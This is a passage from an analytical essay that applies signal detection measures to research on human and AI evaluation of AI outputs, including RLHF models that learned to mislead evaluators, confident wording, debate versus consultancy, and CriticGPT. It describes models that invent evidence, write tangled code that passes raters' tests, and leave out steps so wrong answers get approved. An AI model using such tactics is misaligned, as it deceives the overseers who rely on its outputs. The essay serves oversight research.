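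A rise in c doesn't settle the question either. The value of c rises to 0.30 when only the wrong answers improve, even though the rater treats right answers as before. As with the super-recognisers' training, c changes because the midpoint between the curves moves, while the rater's threshold stays the same.

The last two rows of the table are identical, and more ratings of the same kind would not distinguish them. Hit and false-alarm rates depend only on how far the threshold lies from each curve, so lowering both curves by 0.37 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.37. The Bad News players' general distrust of tweets could likewise come from a shift in the curves or in the threshold.

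The study's design can help separate the two explanations when the rates can't. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* suggests mixing the conditions, so that the animal has no reward-based reason to use a different criterion for each. For AI outputs, this means giving each rater unlabelled answers from both the old model and the new one. A rater who has become generally trusting will approve more from both, so a difference between the models must come from the answers. A confident answer could still make the rater less strict about that answer only. In that case, the two explanations make nearly the same predictions, and choosing between them probably matters little in practice.

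### Confident language

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of style directly. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone, such as to be authoritative and persuasive or to be cautious and uncertain. Workers recruited through Prolific then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully marked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

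| Style | Raters reported a factual error | Experts found a factual error | Most errors the raters can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The raters and the experts ranked the three styles in opposite orders. The raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the experts found the most.

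The last column is calculated from the other two. If raters flagged 2.2% of the assertive outputs and 24.6% contained an error, their hit rate was at most 2.2/24.6, or 9%, and it was lower if any of the flags were false alarms. This assumes the experts' subset is typical of all the outputs. The subset had only about 60 outputs in each style, so the differences between the experts' three figures may be due to chance. The gap between raters and experts on assertive outputs is much too large to be due to chance.

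The data don't show whether assertive language made errors harder to tell from sound statements. Hosking and colleagues report how often raters flagged outputs overall, but calculating d' and c requires separate rates for faulty and sound outputs. Suppose the raters' d' was 1 when the models had no instruction about tone. The fall from 4.3% to 2.2% could then mean that assertive language concealed errors, lowering d' to about 0.24 while raters flagged sound outputs as often as before. It could equally mean that raters became more reluctant to flag assertive text, whether faulty or sound, which would raise their threshold by 0.4 and leave d' at 1.

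Another of their experiments gives some support to a general effect. They showed raters some responses written for a different request. These should have lost marks only for relevance, but the raters also reported more factual errors in them, although they had been instructed to judge facts in absolute terms. A poor overall impression seems to have made raters more doubtful of everything in the response, and a good impression may well do the opposite.

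In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted the errors themselves, which gives a more reliable reference answer. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short moral scenario, an AI's verdict and the AI's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a key step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

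They flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations, which is the false-alarm rate. They flagged 39.4% of those with an omission (d' = 0.75), 69.0% of those with a contradiction (d' = 1.51) and 66.3% of those with an invented detail (d' = 1.44). People are therefore fairly good at noticing errors in the text but much worse at noticing omissions. Leaving out the step that would expose an error could help a wrong answer get approved.

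Park and colleagues also varied the tone, replacing "likely" with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The confident version lowered the odds of a flag by about 39%, which they interpret as reduced scrutiny, while agreement with the verdict and reported trust hardly changed. But fewer flags may mean fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. If the odds fell by 39% for every explanation, flags on contradictions would drop from 69% to about 58% and flags on intact reasoning from 15.5% to about 10%. The d' for contradictions would barely move, from 1.51 to 1.47, while c would rise from 0.26 to 0.54. Distinguishing lower sensitivity from greater reluctance to flag would require false-alarm rates for each tone.

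*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) separated bias from discrimination in AI judges by giving 14 models candidate answers with and without a plausible explanation. Explanations lowered the rejection rate by about 11 percentage points for correct answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones. The judges became more inclined to accept answers, with no clear change in their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points even though the share of wrong answers it caught fell by 8 to 10 points, because it also rejected fewer correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the explanations helped it find errors.

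The wording of the explanation mattered as well as its presence. Explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly more likely to reject, and mismatched ones made them much more likely to, moving c by −0.95 on the scale used here. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that long reasoning might have a similar effect on AI overseers, because each step gives them something else to doubt. Its rival hypothesis is that elaborate reasoning hides errors and lowers d'. Persuasive material can therefore backfire with these models, though people may respond differently.

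### Training on approval

None of these experiments shows that training produces persuasive errors, because the researchers asked for the confident tone or wrote the explanations for the experiment. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. This only hints at an effect of training, because the models differed in many other ways.

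In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, a model saw a question about a long story with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. Both tasks have reliable reference answers, since readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and about 34 tests per problem checked the programs.

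The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One version's reward came from a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments (the task-specific reward), and the other's came from a model of preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots (the general reward). The programming model earned its reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This rule imitated the student raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

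People then judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing which model had written each output. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per item and could consult the story. The programming task had 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per item and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They answered on a five-step confidence scale, and the researchers counted anything above 50% confidence in the output as approval, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting it.

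| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks, but approval rose in all three conditions. Evaluators kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more errors on the trained models' outputs (76% in the general-reward condition), so a few easily misled people can't explain the result.

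Examples from the study suggest why evaluators missed the errors. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, but the evaluator identified only the untrained model's program as faulty.

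When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, approval of wrong answers rose far less. This supports their explanation and suggests that the imperfect reward matters more than reinforcement learning itself.

### Recovering d' and c

Approval of wrong answers rises under all three kinds of persuasion, so the headline figures don't show which one occurred. The published error rates make it possible to estimate the missing false-alarm rate. Let q be the share of answers that are right, M the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, and F the share of right answers that they reject. Then

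error rate = (1 − q) × M + q × F.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a critique of the study, reports that q was about 0.52 before training and 0.50 after in the general-reward reading condition. Before training, 0.408 = 0.48 × 0.467 + 0.52 × F, so F is 0.354. After training, 0.482 = 0.50 × 0.702 + 0.50 × F, so F is 0.262.

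| General-reward reading condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53% | 35% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| After, from approval of wrong answers | 30% | 26% | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| After, from overall approval | 36% | 33% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These values are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated the approval of wrong answers only on questions that both models got wrong, while the error rates cover all the sampled questions. Because of this mismatch, overall approval would have to rise by 16 points to fit the second row, but the published rise is 9.4 points. The third row starts from the same estimate before training but uses the published rise. It gives almost the same d' and a smaller increase in c.

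Discrimination therefore fell from poor to almost none under either calculation. After training, wrong answers looked better by 0.61 standard deviations and right answers by 0.26 in the second row, and by 0.43 and 0.07 in the third. Training seems to have made both kinds of answer more convincing, but wrong answers gained about 0.35 standard deviations more, and some of the same techniques probably helped both. That fits the examples, since a consistent argument improves any answer, while an invented quotation helps most when there is no real one to cite.

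A shift in c alone would not explain the evaluators' errors. If d' had stayed at 0.46 while c rose from 0.15 to 0.58, the error rate on an evenly divided set would have risen from 41% to about 42%, but the observed rate was 48%. The size of the fall in d' is much less certain. Both models were wrong on only about 100 of the sampled questions, and if each output had one rating, the 95% margin on the change in d' would be about ±0.5.

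The remaining conditions require more guesswork. The task-specific version started from the same reading model, so perhaps half of its answers were right too. If so, d' fell from about 0.36 to −0.44, and evaluators approved 65% of the wrong answers but only 48% of the right ones. Like the interrogators who questioned GPT-4.5, they would have been right more often if they had reversed their verdicts.

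For programming, about 35% of the programs were correct before training. Assuming that share stayed the same, d' fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, and evaluators rejected correct programs at least as often as before. So training didn't make programs look better in general. This makes sense because a correct program already passes any valid test an evaluator writes, so learning to pass simple tests can only help faulty ones.

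The increase in c for reading is the hardest result to interpret. Evaluators judged outputs from both models without knowing which was which, so a general loss of vigilance is unlikely to have caused it. Some of the increase may come from the "unsure" answers that counted as rejections. If the trained model's arguments made uncertain evaluators mildly confident, approval would rise for both right and wrong answers. The five-step confidence scale could have yielded a full ROC curve, but the paper reports the confidence distribution only for wrong outputs.

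### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique in December 2025. They had meant to build on the study, and when they reran the reading experiment with the general reward, they reproduced the main computer result, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. But they noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, so they examined the code.

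They found that the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that between 86% and 89% did not contain enough to settle the question. The model therefore had to guess most of the time. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but no part of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

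Under those conditions, learning to persuade was almost the only way to earn more reward. Chandna and colleagues argue that the study therefore doesn't show what happens in a "standard RLHF pipeline", despite claiming to. The paper never mentions the shortened stories or the missing context. It also claims to differ from earlier work because other researchers had set up their experiments to produce deception.

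They then fixed the set-up. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. The new prompts asked the model to reason before answering and marked which of its quotations appeared in the story. As reward increased during training, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

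This is strong evidence that the original result depended on its unusual conditions, but weaker evidence about which condition was responsible. Chandna and colleagues also shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They write that the pattern was "entirely due" to the missing context, but this test doesn't support that, because a different model or different prompts were enough to remove the pattern even with the context missing.

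Their definition of the problem is also narrower than Wen's. They look for reward that rises while accuracy falls, but accuracy barely fell in the original study. The worrying result was that people approved more wrong answers. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more persuasive, and only human raters could show whether it did.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so its measurements stand. Evaluators who could read the story became worse at telling the trained model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their critique offers a different explanation for this decline. If the model also worked from shortened stories when it wrote the answers people judged, it usually lacked the information needed to determine whether an answer was right, so it could not argue better for right answers than for wrong ones. We would then expect a d' close to zero.

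The programming result also holds up better than the reading result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the programming training or the version with the task-specific reward. They also don't dispute that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

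Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They had neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception of humans, so they still considered the behaviour unintended. They wrote that common training software shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long article. They also accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

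The reply's point about time-pressed people would be more convincing if the reward model had been no more limited than the evaluators. The evaluators had three minutes with the story and a d' of 0.46 before training, while the reward model had no story at all. In the programming experiment, the reward model was a better stand-in for human raters. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The programming experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to get past human checks when its reward resembles those checks. The reading experiment shows what can happen when nothing in the training process can check the facts.

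The repaired version still leaves a concern about human feedback, because these evaluators would have rewarded the improvement in accuracy very little. At their hit and false-alarm rates from before training, they approve 65% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, so raising accuracy from 52% to 72% would raise approval by less than four points. The persuasive model gained 9.4 points with no improvement in accuracy. When raters discriminate poorly, a model trained on their approval has more to gain from persuasion than from being right.

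### What lowers a rater's guard

While the studies of style and training changed the AI's outputs, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) changed the rater's experience of the AI and kept the AI's instructions the same. Students answered 30 difficult two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer, and the students could change their answers.

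In one experiment with 420 students, the AI always gave a wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave up their correct answer on the fifth question if the AI had been right on the previous four, compared with 21% if it had been wrong on all four. The AI had the same instructions and argued about the same kind of question in both groups, so the difference must come largely from how much the students trusted it. However, the AI could also see the earlier conversations and might have referred to its record.

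That is the clearest case here of a rater's wariness changing independently of the quality of the argument. The change depended on feedback. Students who never learned the correct answers abandoned their own answers 38% of the time with the reliable AI and 48% with the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance. Professional raters of AI outputs often get no feedback on individual items either, so they may have little chance to become warier of a model that regularly misleads them.

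With feedback, students could come to trust the AI almost completely. In an earlier experiment, the last question was one the students had been unsure of, and the AI answered it correctly for about half of them. Among students whose AI had a perfect record until then, 23 of 24 accepted a wrong answer and 15 of 16 accepted a right one (counts inferred from the published percentages). Two rejections are too few to estimate discrimination.

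People resisted wrong answers much better when they had prior knowledge. In the first conversation, before the AI had a track record, it challenged students on questions where they felt sure of their answer. Across two experiments, they accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. If refusing to switch counts as flagging the AI's answer as wrong, the hit rate is 43% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, so d' is 0.82 and c is 0.59. On the final questions of the experiment with feedback, where students were unsure, they accepted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, giving a d' of −0.21, which doesn't differ reliably from zero.

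Faced with the same persuader, people thus showed some discrimination when they knew something about the subject and none when they didn't. The comparison isn't perfect, because students had seen different records by the final question. But people often ask an AI about a subject because they don't know much about it.

Jones and colleagues also compared full conversations with a one-line hint that only named an answer. Students gave up a confident, correct answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so argument sways students more than just being told which answer an AI favours. But the AI was always wrong on that last question, so the comparison has no false-alarm rate, and we can't tell whether conversation would have been at least as effective at persuading students who were wrong to accept the truth.

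## Judging an adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer

Researchers studying how people might supervise more knowledgeable AI systems assign the adviser's answer at random, which lets them measure both hits and false alarms. In consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. A less knowledgeable judge questions the expert and then chooses between two answers. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers in front of the same kind of judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train truthful AI, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

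In consultancy, the signal is a wrong adviser, so rejecting a wrong adviser is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Here d' measures how well the judge tells right advisers from wrong ones, and c measures trust and is positive for a trusting judge.

### A clumsy persuader and a skilled one

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. The experts could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions, ended each session when they liked, and learned the right answer afterwards.

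Judges were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 consultants and 74% of the time with human consultants. Splitting the sessions by whether the consultant was right shows a much larger difference.

| Consultant | Sessions | Judge correct, right consultant | Judge correct, wrong consultant | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 | 74% | 87% | 1.77 | −0.24 |
| Human | 96 | 88% | 60% | 1.43 | 0.46 |

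With GPT-4, the hit rate is 87% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, so d' is 1.13 + 0.64 = 1.77 and c is −0.5 × (1.13 − 0.64), or about −0.24. The 88% for human consultants arguing for the right answer follows from the 74% average if half of all the human consultants argued for the wrong answer.

Judges were somewhat suspicious of GPT-4 and clearly trusting towards the human consultants, who deceived them 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer. The study is good evidence that the human consultants, who were the better persuaders, won more trust. The difference in bias (c) was 0.70, with a 95% margin of about ±0.4 if the sessions were independent. The human consultants also seem to have made right and wrong advice harder to tell apart, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference in discrimination (d') was 0.34, with a margin of about ±0.9 under the same assumption.

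This trust could have come from better arguments or from judges starting out warier of GPT-4. Human consultants quoted more than twice as much new text from the story per round as GPT-4 did, which would make any case look stronger. Michael and colleagues also suggest that judges who haven't caught GPT-4 in a clear lie may go on doubting it, which would explain why they rejected so many of its right answers. In feedback sessions, the judges shared tips for handling AI consultants, so they probably knew when they were facing one and could have held it to a different standard.

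Most real advisers are right more than half the time, so some trust in them is sensible. If only 10% of consultants were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, a judge with a d' of 1.43 would do best with a c of about 1.5, and would catch only a fifth of the wrong ones. Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst case for training on human approval, so its error rates don't predict how often an AI that is usually right will mislead people.

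### What a second adviser changes

In a debate, the judge must choose between two experts, so a general tendency to trust the speaker helps both sides equally and cancels out.

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. Debate cancels a judge's tendency to trust the adviser, but this explains little of the gain. A judge with a d' of 1.43 and no bias would be right in 76% of consultancies, two points more than the actual judges. By the forced-choice formula, the same judge would be right in Φ(1.43/√2), or 84%, of debates, which matches the actual result. The other eight points could therefore come from having two cases to compare.

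The exact match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in d' allows predictions from about 73% to 92%. Debate clearly helped these judges, and debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. But given the match, we can't conclude that the experts' attacks on each other's claims contributed to the ten-point gain. Two experts who never saw each other's arguments might have produced the same accuracy, and none of the comparisons here includes that arrangement.

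Judges of GPT-4's debates were less accurate than the formula predicts. GPT-4's consultancy d' of 1.77 implies 89% accuracy in forced choice, but the debate judges reached 78%, though with 87 debates it is just possible that the shortfall is due to chance. GPT-4 rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. In consultancy, judges could at least question GPT-4 until they exposed a badly told lie.

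*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories and produced better debates from AI experts. At each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Twenty-one trained human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

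Here too, comparing two cases could account for nearly all of the gain from debate. An accuracy of 78% in consultancy requires a d' of at least 1.54, and more if the judges were biased, so the formula predicts at least 86% in debate. Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds with AI judges. Neither debater has seen the other's argument in the first round, so rebuttals can only start in the second. The AI judges did best after one or two rounds, so long exchanges of rebuttals didn't help them.

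### Does persuasiveness help or hurt?

Khan and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and compared more and less persuasive experts. The judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. This is the paper's main argument for debate, since AI systems will probably become more persuasive.

Part of the decline in judges' accuracy in consultancy follows from judges accepting the consultant's answer more often. The paper measures a consultant's persuasiveness by how often the judge chooses its answer. Half of the assigned answers are wrong, so a consultant that always won would bring the judge's accuracy down to 50%. For example, a judge with a d' of 1.5 who accepts half of all consultants' answers is right 77% of the time. If the judge comes to accept 80% of them, accuracy falls to 67% with no change in d', so a fall in accuracy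 can come entirely from greater trust in consultants.

This can't explain the rise in judges' accuracy in debate, because one debater wins only if the other loses. Since the judge became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, d' must have risen. Skilled advocacy helped right answers more than wrong ones, at least on these questions. A smaller test with human judges fits this, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. Judges were less accurate after debates by two weaker models. When those models acted as consultants, the gap between judges' accuracy with right advisers and with wrong ones was also smaller, which means judges trusted them less.

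The researchers also read the transcripts of all 161 wrong human judgments. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge had accepted the consultant's answer although there was no plausible evidence for it. Most of these mistakes therefore seem to come from wrong arguments that looked sound, and fewer from credulity. We can't be sure of this from the transcripts, because a warier judge might have rejected the same arguments for lack of evidence. In debates, the most common cause of error (67%) was that the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

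Both studies depend on quotations that the judge could trust. Without them, a dishonest expert could invent a different story, and AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed them. By design, the experts' only advantage was having read the text, but a future AI might also reason in ways that a judge can't follow. Khan and colleagues add that their models were trained in ways that favour honesty, so the results may not extend to a model that tries to deceive people. The judges also had no prior opinions about the stories, because they had never read them. In the first study, the judge started within five points of 50:50 in 91% of debates.

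### When the judge already has an opinion

Debate cancels out a judge's general trust in speakers, because that trust helps both sides. But a judge who already believes one answer still favours the side arguing for it, much like a rater who favours the first of two positions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o advisers (debate) or one (consultancy). Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

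The paper reports the consultancy results separately for advisers who agreed with the judge's first answer and those who disagreed, which is enough to calculate d' and c for each group.

| Consultant's position | Wrong consultants rejected | Right consultants rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the judge's first answer | 19% | 10% | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Disagrees with it | 49% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
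| All sessions | 37% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Judges trusted an adviser much more when it agreed with them. Some of this difference was reasonable, even though it looks like people protecting their beliefs. The judges' first answers were right 61% of the time, so advisers who agreed with them were wrong 40% of the time and advisers who disagreed were wrong 63% of the time. With equal stakes, the formula for the best criterion gives about 1.07 for agreeing advisers, which is what the judges used. For disagreeing advisers it gives about −0.8, which is well on the suspicious side, but the judges used 0.34, which is still on the trusting side.

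Giving in too easily therefore hurt the judges' accuracy more than holding out too stubbornly. They switched to a disagreeing consultant's answer in 60% of sessions, including half of those in which the consultant was wrong, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggers resistance. The judges would have done slightly better by ignoring the consultants. They couldn't know exactly how reliable their first answers were, but anyone who thought them better than a guess had a reason to lean towards keeping them when a consultant disagreed.

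Trust also explains much of the difference between the two groups. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by five among sceptical ones. The groups were almost equally accurate in debates, at 71% and 69%, so they differed mainly in consultancy. There, mainstream judges were more trusting, with a c of 0.83 against 0.49 for sceptical judges. Their d' was also lower (0.52 against 0.83), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Even the difference in c is less certain than it would be if each session had a different judge, because each person judged several.

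The d' of 0.67 for consultancy predicts 68% accuracy in forced choice, which is again close to the result for debate. The formula suits this case less well than it suits the stories, because a judge's own knowledge of COVID-19 counts only once, however many advisers there are.

### Knowing when to change an answer

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people's beliefs are weaker, such as fusion energy and mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant answered a more specific question before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the experts.

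Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate. Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The comparison is complicated because the two groups started ten points apart. The debate group had more errors to correct, and a group that started below 50% accuracy would tend to move up towards 50% even if its members only guessed. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% aren't reliably different, and 57.6% of 92 people isn't reliably above chance.

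One way to get around the unequal start is to treat the judge's own first answer as the item being judged. A wrong first answer counts as the signal, and changing an answer counts as flagging it. A d' above zero then means that people were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. The table shows this d' for both studies, calculated from the published changes of answer.

| Subject and format | Wrong first answers changed | Right first answers changed | d' |
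|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 0.39 |
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% | −0.07 |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% | 0.87 |

Debate helped in both studies, and by a similar amount. Its advantage over consultancy came from keeping judges from abandoning right answers. The newer paper's title might suggest that debate corrects more mistakes, but judges corrected about as many after hearing a single consultant. A consultant who is right leads some judges to correct their mistakes, but one who is wrong misleads others. In a debate, a judge who starts with the right answer always hears someone defend it.

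Prior beliefs still affected the verdicts. After the debates, 70% of the people with a true general belief answered correctly, compared with 44% of those with a false one. This 26-point gap was down from 42 points before the debates. Neither group's improvement is statistically reliable by itself, so the study doesn't show whether debate helps people with false beliefs more. Those people also had more room to improve.

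Carro and colleagues don't separate their consultancy results by whether the consultant was right, so readers can't calculate trust in the adviser as they can for the COVID-19 study. They also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them, so some reference answers may be wrong.

The benefit may not extend to questions other than the one debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58% of the time, which again isn't reliably better than guessing.

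### Faces with advice attached

AI advice is usually shorter than a debate. In Pearson, Dror and colleagues' *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. The researchers made up a one-line prediction for each face, and half of the predictions were wrong. They attributed the predictions to an AI for some participants and to people for others. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones.

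Pearson and colleagues define a hit as a correct answer when the guidance was correct, and a false alarm as a wrong answer when the guidance was wrong. In both cases the participant agreed with the guidance, so d' measures how much more often people followed good advice than bad, and c measures a leaning towards following advice. They report a d' of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, and conclude that participants could tell real faces from synthetic ones and leaned towards answering "real". But c would measure a leaning towards one of those answers only if hits were defined by the type of face, such as a real face called real or a synthetic face called synthetic.

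A participant who called every face real would agree with half of the correct predictions and half of the wrong ones, because the researchers balanced real and synthetic faces across both. Their c would be zero, despite the most extreme possible bias towards "real". A participant who always followed the guidance would agree with all 80 predictions and have a strongly negative c, despite calling exactly half the faces real. The published −0.28 therefore shows that participants tended to follow the guidance. With wrong guidance as the signal, as in consultancy, it becomes +0.28, which indicates a moderate degree of trust. Measuring any bias towards "real" would take a separate calculation from participants' answers to real and synthetic faces.

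The conclusion about skill still holds, because participants were right about 66% of the time, which requires a d' of at least 0.8 for telling the faces apart.

But someone who judged the faces fairly well without ever looking at the predictions would also agree with more correct predictions than wrong ones, so the d' of 0.90 doesn't support the paper's claim that people used the guidance strategically. The participants who said they had read the guidance but not used it had the highest d', about 1.03, agreeing with 29.6 correct predictions and 14.0 wrong ones. Those who said they had always used it agreed with 29.6 and 20.1, for a d' of about 0.64. To find out whether anyone used the guidance selectively, the researchers would have needed to record each person's answer before showing them the prediction, as in the COVID-19 study.

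Labelling the guidance as AI or human made no reliable difference to d' or c. People with more favourable attitudes to AI had a lower d', but their c was no different, so there is no sign that they followed the guidance more. Willingness to trust other people predicted c, which means that trusting people were slightly more likely to take the advice. Pearson and colleagues misread this result as trusting people calling more faces real, which they find hard to reconcile with their other results.

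## Code review with AI critics: bugs found against false alarms

The advisers in those studies argued for one of two answers. A code reviewer has the more open task of reading a program and writing down whatever is wrong with it. Here the signal is a bug, a hit is a comment that points out a real bug, and a false alarm is a comment about a bug that isn't there.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. A review can contain several comments, each attached to a quoted passage. To make training data, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, so they knew which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers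 trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic by RLHF.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Some worked in a team with the AI, using the critic's comments as a first draft. They often deleted some of these comments and less often added their own.

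The researchers compared people, critics and teams on two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted some bugs after checking that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The others were natural errors by ChatGPT that an earlier human rater had noticed. Both ways of choosing bugs should have helped the human reviewers, but the critics still caught many more of the inserted bugs. CriticGPT had been trained on similar bugs, but ordinary ChatGPT, which had not, also caught more of them than the people did.

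Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred critiques by people using CriticGPT to those by people working alone in 60% of comparisons. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time, but that figure is this same preference rate, not how many bugs were caught.

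When judges choose between two reviews, they weigh bugs found against false alarms however they think right. A critic could therefore win more comparisons by finding more bugs, by inventing fewer, or by writing longer reviews for judges who don't much mind invented bugs. The separate ratings show that the AI critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, and teams of people using CriticGPT fell between CriticGPT and people alone. OpenAI acknowledged that invented bugs sometimes led contractors to label answers wrongly.

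### Longer reviews and better reviews

McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's reviews longer or shorter without retraining it. Their search procedure forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some passage of the code, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another comment onto each, and repeats. After four rounds there are 28 candidate reviews, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

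reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

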